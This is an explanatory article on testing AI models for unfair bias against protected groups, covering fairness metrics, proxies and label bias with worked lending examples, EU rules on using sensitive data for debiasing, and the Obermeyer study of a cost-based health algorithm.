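# Testing AI models for unfair bias: protected attributes, ground truth and the choice of fairness metric

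## The parts of a fairness test

A fairness test checks whether a model that produces outputs about people works differently for different groups of them. Lenders use such models to judge loan applications, employers use them to screen CVs, and welfare agencies, hospitals and police forces use their own versions. Each person in the test has an output from the model and a known or recorded fact that the output should match. The tester compares the two to see whether the match differs by race, sex, age or another personal attribute. *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency* describes the fairness test in AI Verify, a voluntary testing framework launched in 2022, in much the same way.

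For a long time lenders and insurers tried to prevent bias by keeping protected attributes out of the data. Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, argue that machine learning has made this safeguard largely obsolete. Their discussion paper comes from the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, but does not state its official position. A postcode, a type of telephone or a pattern of spending can reveal a good deal about a person's ethnic origin, and a model with enough of these variables can reconstruct the missing attribute. A permitted variable that carries such information is called a proxy. Because of proxies, a tester has to examine a model's outputs and not just its list of inputs.

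### Outputs, scores and thresholds

The output of a model is whatever it returns for a person, such as a number, a category, a recommendation or a passage of text. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), a glossary from two international standards bodies, uses "prediction" for the primary output of any AI system. A prediction in this sense need not be about the future, so the diagnosis of a power failure that has already happened counts as one.

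In lending, a model usually produces a score first, such as the estimated probability that an applicant will repay, and the decision comes afterwards. The lender picks a decision threshold, say 0.60, approves everyone at or above it and refuses everyone below. If the lender raises the threshold to 0.70, fewer loans go to people who will default, but the lender also turns away more people who would have repaid. To reduce both kinds of mistake at once, the lender needs a score that predicts repayment more accurately, because changing the threshold alone can't do it.

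A gap between two groups' loan approval rates may come from the scores, the threshold, or both. A tester can miss a problem that the threshold creates if they examine only the scores, and may be unable to tell where a problem started from the decisions alone.

This scheme is harder to apply to language models, because many different texts can be acceptable replies to one request and there is often no single true value to check a reply against. When the text feeds a decision about a person, though, a tester can count the decisions. If a bank officer approves or refuses loans based on a language model's summaries of the files, Chhun and colleagues would apply the ordinary fairness metrics to the whole process, with the language model as one step.

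### Ground truth, labels and base rates

Ground truth is the fact about each person that the developer built the model to predict. In the lending case, it is whether the applicant repays. Chhun and colleagues use "creditworthy" to mean a borrower who actually repays, not one who the model predicts will repay.

A label is the value recorded in a dataset to stand in for the ground truth, and it can be wrong. A clerk may enter a default against the wrong customer, or a police database may record arrests when the tester needs to know about crimes. Many engineers also call the recorded value "ground truth", and ISO/IEC defines the term that way, noting that the labelled value need not always match the real-world one. Using separate terms is safer, because a tester who confuses the two can compare a model's outputs with incorrect labels and report that the model is accurate.

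A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted fact is true. Base rates often differ between groups, and the rates alone do not show whether the reason is innocent. An illness can be more common in one sex than in the other. A group that has had worse schools and jobs for decades may repay loans at a lower rate, which reflects a history that many people would call unjust.

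### Protected and sensitive attributes

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law forbids discrimination. A sensitive attribute is any attribute that an organisation chooses to test, whether or not the law protects it. For example, a bank might compare rural with urban customers, though no statute requires it to.

Usage of "protected" and "sensitive" also varies. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) uses "protected" for the legal category and "sensitive" for the variable that represents it in the data, which may be missing or inferred. In European data protection law, "sensitive data" is the common name for a list of special categories that includes health and ethnic origin but not sex or age. Readers of a test report should check which meaning of "sensitive"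 the tester intended.

The law distinguishes two ways in which a decision can go wrong on a protected attribute.

Direct discrimination is treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, as when a lender lowers the scores of applicants of one religion. The nearest term in US law is disparate treatment.

Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that, without adequate justification, puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage. It does not have to be intentional. The nearest term in US law is disparate impact.

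Most unfair bias in models is indirect, because few developers write a protected attribute into the rules but many include proxies. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report on bias in AI systems, gives the example of a CV-screening algorithm that favours years of continuous service. This disadvantages carers returning to the workforce, who are more often women, so the algorithm can put women at a disadvantage even if its rules don't mention sex.

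### A lending example

A hypothetical lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in Group A and 1,000 in Group B. In Group A, 700 would repay a loan, so the base rate is 70%. In Group B, 400 would repay, so the base rate is 40%. The lender's model approves 630 of the 700 Group A applicants who would repay and 60 of the 300 who would not. In Group B, it approves 320 of the 400 who would repay and 60 of the 600 who would not.

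A confusion matrix is a table that sorts people by what the model decided and what was true of them. It has four cells when there are two possible decisions and two possible facts. A fairness test needs one matrix for each group.

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A, approved** | 630 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 690 |
| **Group A, refused** | 70 (false negatives) | 240 (true negatives) | 310 |
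| **Group B, approved** | 320 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 380 |
| **Group B, refused** | 80 (false negatives) | 540 (true negatives) | 620 |

In these names, "positive" or "negative" refers to the decision, and "true" or "false" refers to whether the decision was correct. A false negative therefore means refusing a loan to somebody who would have repaid it, and a false positive means lending to somebody who will default.

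In lending, the positive decision is the one the applicant wants, but in other fields it can be one the person doesn't want. In the published debate over COMPAS, a tool that some US courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend, a "positive" is a high-risk rating, and a false positive is a person whom the tool wrongly rated as high risk. Anyone comparing error rates across fields has to check which outcome the tester called positive before deciding whom an error harms.

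The table also shows whether each of the 2,000 people would repay a loan. A real lender sees repayment only from the people it lends to, so it would have to estimate how the 930 it refused split between the two columns.

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. In Group A, the model correctly approves 630 people who would repay and refuses 240 who would not, so 870 of its 1,000 decisions are correct, or 87%. In Group B, it correctly approves 320 and refuses 540, which makes 860, or 86%. A developer who looked only at these two percentages would conclude that the model serves both groups about equally well.

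It does not, at least for applicants who would repay. The model turns away 70 of the 700 good applicants in Group A, which is one in ten, and 80 of the 400 in Group B, which is one in five. Accuracy hides this difference because it pools both kinds of mistake and the groups have different base rates. Group B contains many more people who would not repay, and the model's correct refusals of most of them offset its worse record with good applicants. Even a lender that refused everybody in Group B would make the correct decision 600 times in 1,000.

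*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a more realistic example of the same problem. A credit model can maximise a lender's overall profit, and so look good on average, while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants because its training data encode the effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

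People use "bias" and "discrimination" loosely, and often interchangeably. Chhun and colleagues set up a stricter vocabulary with three levels.

A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in a model's behaviour, outputs or performance. For example, the lender above approves 690 people in Group A and 380 in Group B. Finding a disparity requires only measuring the difference and allowing for chance. Disparities are very common because any lending model that uses income, for instance, will give different scores to groups with different incomes.

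A bias is a disparity that departs from a stated standard, so nobody can call a model biased without first naming the standard. The standard is often some form of accuracy, but it could be quality of service, as with a chatbot that interprets some customers' messages less reliably than others'. The same counts from the lender's model can lead to different conclusions under different standards. If overall accuracy should be equal, the model misses the standard by a single percentage point, which most people would accept. If people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to, the model is plainly biased, because it refuses good applicants in Group B at twice the rate of those in Group A.

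Discrimination is a bias that somebody judges unacceptable, given the use of the model, the harm it does, the rights at stake and the law. A supervisor such as the ACPR applies a legal standard, while a company may hold itself to a stricter one for ethical reasons. Either way, somebody has to judge the situation, and a statistic alone is not enough. Similarly, Grazioso and colleagues say that under European law a statistical disparity does not by itself amount to discrimination, although it can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

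A tester who finds a bias will want to know whether it comes from the data or the model. Chhun and colleagues describe one method, which is to compare the gap between groups in the model's outputs with the gap in a reference variable, such as actual repayment. If the gap in the outputs is larger, the model has amplified an existing difference, and the developer probably needs to change the training or the threshold. If the two gaps are about equal, the model has passed the difference on, and the tester should look at how the data were collected or selected.

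For the invented lender, the gap in approvals is 310 per 1,000 applicants and the gap in repayment is 300, so the model has mostly reproduced an existing difference. This does not show that the model is fair, because the comparison offsets wrong refusals against wrong approvals and so barely reflects the extra refusals of good applicants in Group B. The comparison is also only as reliable as the repayment records used as the reference variable. If those records are skewed, part of the "existing" difference is an artefact.

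Other sources define bias differently. ISO/IEC defines it as any systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups, whether or not the difference is wrong, and points out that a classifier without bias in this sense would have to give everything the same label. Grazioso and colleagues include unfairness in the definition. The same lending model is therefore biased by construction under the ISO/IEC definition, biased relative to a standard for Chhun and colleagues, and biased for Grazioso and colleagues only if the disadvantage is unfair. The ACPR paper's version is the most practical of these for a tester, since it requires the tester to state the standard. ISO/IEC declines to define "fairness", saying that its meaning varies too much between cultures, generations and political opinions.

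### The tester's choices

Before calculating anything, the tester has to choose which attributes to test and how to divide people into groups. A model may appear fair between men and women, and between young and old people, but still treat young women unfairly. The tester then has to decide which recorded fact to use as the ground truth for each person, and how to handle people for whom it was never observed, such as refused applicants.

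Once the tester has the groups and labels, they choose a metric to compare the groups. In the lender's case, they could check for equal approval rates, equal error rates among people who would (or would not) repay, or equal repayment rates among approved applicants. When the groups have different base rates, as here, the model cannot meet all three criteria. To check separately whether the attribute itself changes the output, the tester can run a flip test, which changes only the attribute, or a signal of it such as a first name, in each application.

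Then the tester must set how large a gap has to be before it counts. This threshold is separate from the one the lender applies to scores, and it depends partly on the size of each group, since small groups can produce large gaps by chance. The tester also needs to know what the relevant discrimination law requires somebody to show, because a court may consider a comparison that the chosen metric leaves out.

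All of this affects the final choice of metric and the written reasons for it. Chhun and colleagues object to leaving that choice to data scientists alone, which they say often happens. They think a bank's board should set the broad fairness policy, much as it sets the bank's risk appetite, and the technical staff should then translate the policy into metrics and document what they did.

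## Deciding which attributes to test

A tester usually starts with the attributes that discrimination law protects in the country and sector where an organisation will use the model. The organisation's own policy may add more. The list often shrinks because the tester can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Chhun and colleagues report that most of the banks and insurers at workshops the ACPR held in 2025 collected only sex, age and place of residence, plus health data for certain insurance policies. A bank with only those records can't compare ethnic or religious groups, although the law protects both attributes.

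### The legal lists

| Law | Attributes |
|---|---|
| **EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21** | Age, sex, sexual orientation, disability, race, colour, ethnic origin, social origin, national minority membership, language, religion, belief, opinions (political or not), genetic features, birth, property; nationality in a separate paragraph |
| **French Penal Code, Article 225-1** | 26 grounds, among them origin, sex, age, pregnancy, physical appearance, surname, place of residence, economic vulnerability and union activity |
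| **UK Equality Act 2010** | Age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation |
| **US federal employment statutes** | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age from 40 upwards, disability, genetic information |
| **US Equal Credit Opportunity Act** | Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, past use of consumer credit rights |
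| **Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act** | Age, nationality, sex, marital status, pregnancy, caregiving responsibilities, race, religion, language ability, disability, mental health conditions |

A list of attributes that suits one model can be wrong for another in the same country, because legal protections can depend on what the model is used for. US federal law protects disability in hiring, but the credit statute does not mention it. The credit statute does cover marital status, which federal law does not protect in hiring. In the UK, an employer may not discriminate against someone for being married, but the part of the Equality Act that covers services, including loans, leaves marriage out. Singapore's Workplace Fairness Act, passed in January 2025, applies only to employment.

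The Charter's list of attributes is open-ended, because it is introduced by "such as". The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states, so a private lender's duties come mostly from EU directives and national statutes. The directives forbid discrimination by race or sex in the sale of services, but they cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only at work. National laws often go further. The French code includes place of residence, which Chhun and colleagues treat as an ordinary variable when they discuss European law. A French lender therefore has a reason to compare districts directly, whether or not districts correlate with ethnic origin.

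Some attributes are protected more strictly than others. Chhun and colleagues describe the rules on age in finance as fairly flexible, because age affects how long a borrower has left to repay and how stable their income is likely to be. Treating people differently by sex is much harder to justify. Both attributes belong in the test, but a gap between age groups may have a lawful explanation that a gap between men and women lacks.

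### Where the Charter and the GDPR differ

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, names "special categories" of personal data that an organisation may not process unless an exemption applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Chhun and colleagues compared these categories with the attributes that discrimination law protects and found only a partial overlap, although people often assume the two lists are the same.

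| | Attributes |
|---|---|
| **On both lists** | Ethnic origin, religion or belief, political opinions, sexual orientation, genetic data; health and disability in part |
| **Charter only** | Sex, age, nationality, social origin and property, language |
| **GDPR only** | Biometric data, trade union membership |

The Charter and the GDPR overlap only partly on health because the Charter lists disability while the GDPR lists health data. Information about a short illness is health data, but the illness is not usually a disability.

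The lists differ because discrimination law mostly deals with the effects of decisions, while the GDPR regulates how organisations collect and use data. Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, so a lender needs a lawful reason to use them but not the special exemption it would need for ethnic origin or religion. This helps to explain why so many published tests compare men with women and so few in Europe compare ethnic groups.

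### Attributes added by policy

A company may test more attributes than the law requires. For example, a bank might compare people with permanent jobs against people on short contracts. Many fairness researchers test the "foreign worker" field in the German credit dataset because of its connection with race and national origin.

People affected by a model's decisions may want to test more attributes than its developers do. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) built a credit model on the German data and, in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to assess it. In individual sessions, each participant chose the features to check, ranked them, picked metrics and set limits, while thinking aloud. The participants chose features far beyond the legally protected ones. Experts, by contrast, often test a single protected attribute such as sex, and sometimes add race or age.

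The dataset probably accounts for part of this result. Only two of its 20 features, age and sex, are legally protected, so anyone who wanted to check a third had to choose an unprotected one. A study of 26 people can't show how common a concern is in the population. It does suggest that an organisation should consult affected people before it settles its list of attributes, and Australian government guidance on *Fairness* recommends doing so when agencies define the term.

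An attribute such as income needs care because a lending model is supposed to treat people with different incomes differently. A gap between income groups is therefore certain to appear. If a company puts income on its list, it should write down what it is worried about, for example that the model refuses low earners who would repay.

### Turning an attribute into a variable

The law protects attributes such as age and race, but a test needs a column with a value for each person. Somebody has to choose the possible values, and this choice can change the result.

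Age is the simplest case. Chhun and colleagues give ten-year bands as an example. US employment law suggests a single line at 40, because the federal statute protects only workers of that age or older. Suppose a lender approves 30% of its 100 applicants aged 18 to 24, 60% of its 400 applicants aged 25 to 39, and 58% of those aged 40 or over. With a single line at 40, the younger group's approval rate is 54%, four points below the older group's. With a separate band for applicants aged 18 to 24, their rate is 28 points below that of applicants aged 40 or over. The tester should set the bands before looking at the results, since anyone who sets them afterwards can make a gap appear or disappear.

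The tester must also decide what to compare each group with. In the lending example, the model approves 69% of Group A and 38% of Group B, a gap of 31 points. If the tester compares Group B with all applicants, whose approval rate is 53.5%, the gap is only 15.5 points, because Group B's low rate pulls the average down. US employment guidelines avoid this problem by using the group with the highest selection rate as the reference group, which need not be the majority.

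When an attribute has more than two groups, testers sometimes merge the smaller ones into "other" or "non-white". If Group B consists of two communities of 500 applicants each, and the lender approves 240 people in the first and 140 in the second, their approval rates are 48% and 28%. The merged rate of 38% understates the gap between Group A and the second community, which is 41 points. Grazioso and colleagues avoid merging by comparing every pair of groups and reporting the largest difference.

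They found that merging the possible outputs causes a similar problem. They trained a model to sort people into three classes by income and education, and compared its outputs for men and women. The largest gap between the sexes in any class was 32 percentage points. When they reduced the outputs to "low income and low education" against everything else, the gap was five points. Part of this drop is expected, because their full measure reports the largest gap in any class, so no single class can exceed it. But testing a model with several outcomes, such as loan tiers, as though it had two can still hide a large gap.

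People don't always fit the categories. If an applicant's parents are from two ethnic groups, the tester could put the applicant in a "mixed" category or count the applicant in both groups. Counting applicants twice makes the group totals add up to more than the number of applicants. Either method can work if the tester states which one they used.

Blank answers are riskier, because people who leave a question blank may differ from those who answer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants in Group B don't state their group, and the lender approved only 20 of them. It approved 360 of the other 800, or 45%. A tester who drops the blanks would report a gap of 24 points with Group A, when the real gap is 31. Reporting "unknown" as a separate category, with its size and approval rate, at least lets readers see the problem.

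### Crossing attributes

Testing one attribute at a time can miss unfairness completely. A lender might have equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women as applicants, and approve 70% of the younger men and older women but only 30% of the older men and younger women. The approval rate would then be 50% for men, for women, for younger people and for older people. Separate tests for sex and age would find no difference, though half the applicants have an approval rate 40 percentage points lower than the other half. Computer scientists call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a chosen result.

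The remedy is to test intersections, which are groups defined by two or more attributes, such as women under 25. Grazioso and colleagues list every combination and give each one its own code in a new column, which then works like any other attribute with many groups.

Testing combinations of attributes is difficult because the groups quickly become small. The table below divides the lender's 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,100 would repay, by six ethnic categories, two sexes and five age bands.

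| Attributes | Groups | Average applicants per group | Average who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic category | 6 | 333 | 183 |
| Ethnic category and sex | 12 | 167 | 92 |
| Ethnic category, sex and age band | 60 | 33 | 18 |

These are averages, and real groups vary in size. An ethnic category with 2% of the applicants has 40 people. About 20 would be women, and perhaps four of those would be in the youngest age band. If the lender refused one more of those four, the group's approval rate would fall by 25 percentage points, so the tester needs a minimum group size and a measure of uncertainty.

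Chhun and colleagues say that researchers broadly agree on testing intersections of attributes where the data allow, but the financial firms in the ACPR workshops almost always tested one attribute at a time. They don't think the difficulty of testing intersections is insurmountable in finance, since most firms hold only two or three relevant attributes. Sex and five age bands would divide the 2,000 applicants into ten groups of 200 on average, which is manageable largely because ethnic origin is missing from the data.

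If a group is too small, the tester can merge it with a similar one or widen the age bands, though either step may hide the difference the tester is looking for. The tester can also have an algorithm search for the combinations with the largest gaps. This can find groups that nobody had thought to check, but a search through hundreds of small groups will also turn up some large gaps by chance, so the tester should check the result on fresh data.

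### Why deleting the attribute doesn't work

Researchers call the practice of deleting race or sex from a model's inputs fairness through unawareness. It fails because the remaining inputs include proxies.

Suppose half of the lender's 2,000 applicants live in the north of a city and half in the south. The north has 800 applicants from Group A and 200 from Group B, and the south has the reverse. Wherever they live, 70% of Group A and 40% of Group B would repay. A model estimates repayment from the district alone. In the north, 560 people from Group A and 80 from Group B would repay, so the model gives everyone there a score of 0.64. Everyone in the south gets 0.46. With a threshold of 0.60, the lender approves the whole north and refuses the whole south.

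The lender has therefore approved 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B without recording anybody's group. In this example, district affects repayment only through the group, so the model has used district purely as a stand-in for it. Deleting the attribute narrowed the gap, because a model that saw only the group would have approved everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B. But most of the gap remains, and the lender now also refuses 200 people in Group A because of their neighbours' group.

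Without the group column, the tester can't measure any of this. According to the lender's file, every applicant in the north was approved and none in the south, but the tester can't calculate the 80% and the 20% from it. A lender can remove an attribute from the model's inputs and still keep it in a restricted file that only the testers use.

Deleting the proxies as well is rarely a good answer. Many of them help to predict repayment for legitimate reasons, and the law does not ban every proxy. In the 2011 Test-Achats case, the EU's highest court ended the use of sex in insurance pricing. Under the European Commission's guidance, as described by Chhun and colleagues, car insurers may still use engine size because it relates directly to the risk, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. They may not use a driver's height, because it relates to the risk only by indicating the driver's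 sex.

To find proxies for a protected attribute in a dataset, a tester can train a second model to predict the attribute from the other inputs. If that model does much better than guessing, the inputs carry information about the attribute. For this check, the tester needs to know the attribute for at least some people.

### When the attribute is missing

The most reliable way to find out someone's ethnic group or religion is to ask them, because the person's own answer is usually the best available standard for attributes that depend on identity. But people can refuse, and those who expect discrimination have the most reason to. Some will also wonder why a lender wants to know. It helps to ask after the decision, explain the purpose and keep the answers from the staff who handle applications.

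When people haven't been asked about an attribute, a tester may try to infer it. For sex, the usual clue is a first name. This works well for Mary but badly for Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany. A tester can also learn little about a person's gender identity from a first name.

The best-known method for estimating race in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it for health data, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, later used it to look for discrimination in car loans. US rules require mortgage lenders to ask about race but generally forbid most other consumer lenders to do so, so those other lenders need a method like this.

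BISG starts with a census table that gives the racial make-up of people with each surname. It then updates those percentages with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The new evidence is where the person lives:

P(group | surname, area) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Take an applicant whose surname belongs to Group B in 70% of cases and to Group A in 30%. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 2 in every 10,000 members of Group B nationally and 8 in every 10,000 members of Group A. The tester multiplies the two figures for each group:

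- Group B: 0.70 × 2 = 1.4
- Group A: 0.30 × 8 = 2.4

The total is 3.8, so the probability that the applicant belongs to Group B is 1.4 ÷ 3.8, or about 37%. Group B was more likely based on the surname alone, but adding the address makes Group A more likely. The formula uses the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood, not the neighbourhood's racial make-up. A tester who mixes these up will count the overall size of each group twice. The formula assumes that, within a group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in any given place, which is only roughly true.

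### How inference distorts the gap

Once the tester has a probability for each person, one way to compare groups is to put everyone in their most likely group. Suppose this places 20% of each group in the wrong one, and that these mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan. The inferred Group A then contains 800 real members, 69% of whom the lender approved, and 200 people from Group B, 38% of whom it approved. The overall approval rate is 62.8% for the inferred Group A and, by the same calculation, 44.2% for the inferred Group B. The measured gap is 18.6 points, smaller than the true gap of 31, because random mistakes mix the groups together and make them look more alike.

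In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be random. BISG tends to misplace members of Group B who live in mostly Group A neighbourhoods, and these people may be richer than average. Suppose the lender approved 120 of the 200 misplaced people from Group B, and 80 of the 200 misplaced people from Group A, who live in poorer areas. The inferred Group A now has 730 approvals per 1,000 and the inferred Group B has 340, a measured gap of 39 points. The method makes as many mistakes as before, but it now overstates the gap, so the tester cannot tell from the method's accuracy which way the result is wrong.

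The other option is to use the probabilities as weights. The applicant above would count as 0.37 of a person in Group B and 0.63 in Group A. This removes the need for a cut-off, but it can hide even blatant discrimination. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants with that surname in that neighbourhood, 37 from Group B and 63 from Group A, and approve everyone in Group A and nobody in Group B. Because all 100 have the same weights, the tester would calculate an approval rate of 63% for both groups and find no gap.

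The best protection against errors in inferred attributes is to ask a sample of applicants for the true ones. The tester can then measure how often the inference is wrong, separately for approved and refused applicants, and correct the estimated gap. Without such a sample, an inferred gap is a reason to investigate, and the absence of a gap is weak evidence that the model is fair.

Inferring people's attributes also doesn't avoid European privacy law. The GDPR covers data "revealing" racial or ethnic origin, so a tester who guesses people's ethnic origin to sort them by it is very likely processing special-category data.

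### Permission to use sensitive data in the EU

Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, describes a conflict between discrimination law and data protection law. European developers may need to know people's ethnic origin to find discrimination, while the GDPR generally forbids using that information. Explicit consent is one exception, but the data will be missing for anyone who refuses.

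Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 created a narrow exception for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring. Providers could process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, in order to protect people from the discrimination that biased systems might cause (Recital 70). A provider is roughly the organisation that develops a system or has it developed. A bank that only used a scoring system bought from another company was a "deployer" under the Act, and the exception did not cover deployers.

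That changed in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) and put a broader Article 4a in its place. The regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to the deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. All of them have to meet the same conditions:

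- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
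- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have worked.

For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a gives them permission but does not oblige them to test. Providers of high-risk systems have separate duties to examine bias, which Grazioso and colleagues say will apply to systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the permission applies earlier so that providers can prepare.

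The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the extension in a joint opinion in January 2026, when it was still a proposal. Pingen, in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, describes the extension as one of their central concerns. More organisations would hold lists of people's ethnic origin, health and religion, which could leak or later be used for other purposes, even discrimination. The regulators wanted to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias was serious enough, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

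The main reply is that a ban on the data also harms people, who may never find out that a model treated them unfairly. The regulators accepted much of this. The law firm Reed Smith notes in *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* that they acknowledged that undetected bias carries risks too. The final text allows organisations to use the data only where strictly necessary, with no exceptions, which partly meets the regulators' objection. Whether it is enough will depend on enforcement, because each organisation first judges for itself whether it needs the data.

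The conditions also make some tests harder. A lender that deletes the data after correcting its model will have to collect them again to check the model a year later. The ban on access by other parties appears to prevent the lender from sending the file to an outside auditor, who may have to work inside the lender's systems or see only the totals. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that even an organisation that is allowed to use data on ethnic origin won't always be able to build a system that doesn't discriminate.

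The rules may change again, because a separate proposal, the data omnibus, would amend EU data protection law more generally. Member states agreed their position on it on 21 October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), but they must still negotiate it with the European Parliament.

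## What counts as ground truth

Once a tester has the groups, they need to define the ground truth exactly. In the lending example it is whether the applicant would repay, but "repay" is too vague to test. One borrower might pay an instalment a week late, and another might default in the ninth year of a ten-year loan. An exact definition states the event, the period and the conditions. The lender could define a good applicant as one who, if given the loan on its usual terms, would never fall more than 90 days behind in the first two years. The definition needs the words "if given the loan" because refused applicants have a ground truth too, even though nobody observes it.

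Few datasets contain the fact in this form, and most instead contain labels that somebody decided were close enough. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), a paper on algorithms that support human decisions, distinguishes the outcome people care about from the "proxy label" in the data. "Substitute" is a clearer word here, because "proxy" already means a stand-in for a protected attribute.

### Facts, events, substitutes and ratings

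Sometimes the label directly records the fact that the system is meant to determine. For a face-matching system, the ground truth is whether two photographs show the same person. A tester who took both photographs and checked the volunteers' identities knows the answer, barring an occasional clerical error.

Other labels record an event that an institution noticed. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but developers only have records of whom the police arrested. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle, where police arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same, because they concentrated on certain areas. It also cites a study that used mobile phone movement to measure speeding. The rate of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even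 after the researchers allowed for how much people sped.

A convenient substitute is a quantity already measured for another purpose. Insurers record the cost of every treatment because they have to pay for it, so developers of health-care models often use cost as a measure of illness. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed that this can go badly wrong in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

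A human rating is one person's judgement of another, such as a manager's appraisal used as a measure of job performance. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that racial and gender biases affect supervisors' ratings. If managers rate women lower than men for the same work, a hiring model that copies those ratings will look accurate when tested against them.

Some labels combine a judgement with an event. A diagnosis of diabetes is a doctor's judgement, but it happens only if the patient sees a doctor. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted diagnoses from age, race and body mass index. The model underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, with especially large errors for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

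Label bias is systematic rather than random error in a label. It matters most to a fairness test when the error is larger for one group than for another. Statisticians can sometimes correct for it if they know how the error arises. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) models diabetes and its diagnosis separately, and lets the chance of a diagnosis depend on health insurance. This method predicted diabetes better than ordinary regression on the diagnoses did, but it needs outside knowledge of how much insurance affects diagnosis.

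### The Obermeyer study

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

Outside researchers can rarely examine such an algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues obtained its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records from a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race. The researchers compared data from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

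At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients therefore had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

The explanation was the label, because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict what each patient's care would cost in the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest reasons including transport, competing demands from work and childcare,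 distrust of the health system, and doctors' own biases. By predicting cost accurately, the algorithm therefore ranked Black patients as healthier than they were.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many people this affected. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic illnesses. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

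*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes this rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The original researchers tested that change in a separate experiment, where the effect was smaller. They trained three new models that differed only in the label and tested them on a held-out third of the data.

| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
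|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| **Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays)** | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| **Active chronic illnesses** | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. The simulation raised it more, partly because it used the patients' actual illnesses, data no model could have had in advance.

Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. A difference of that size could easily be chance.

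The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. It counted 48,772 more active chronic illnesses among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Later work on the same case

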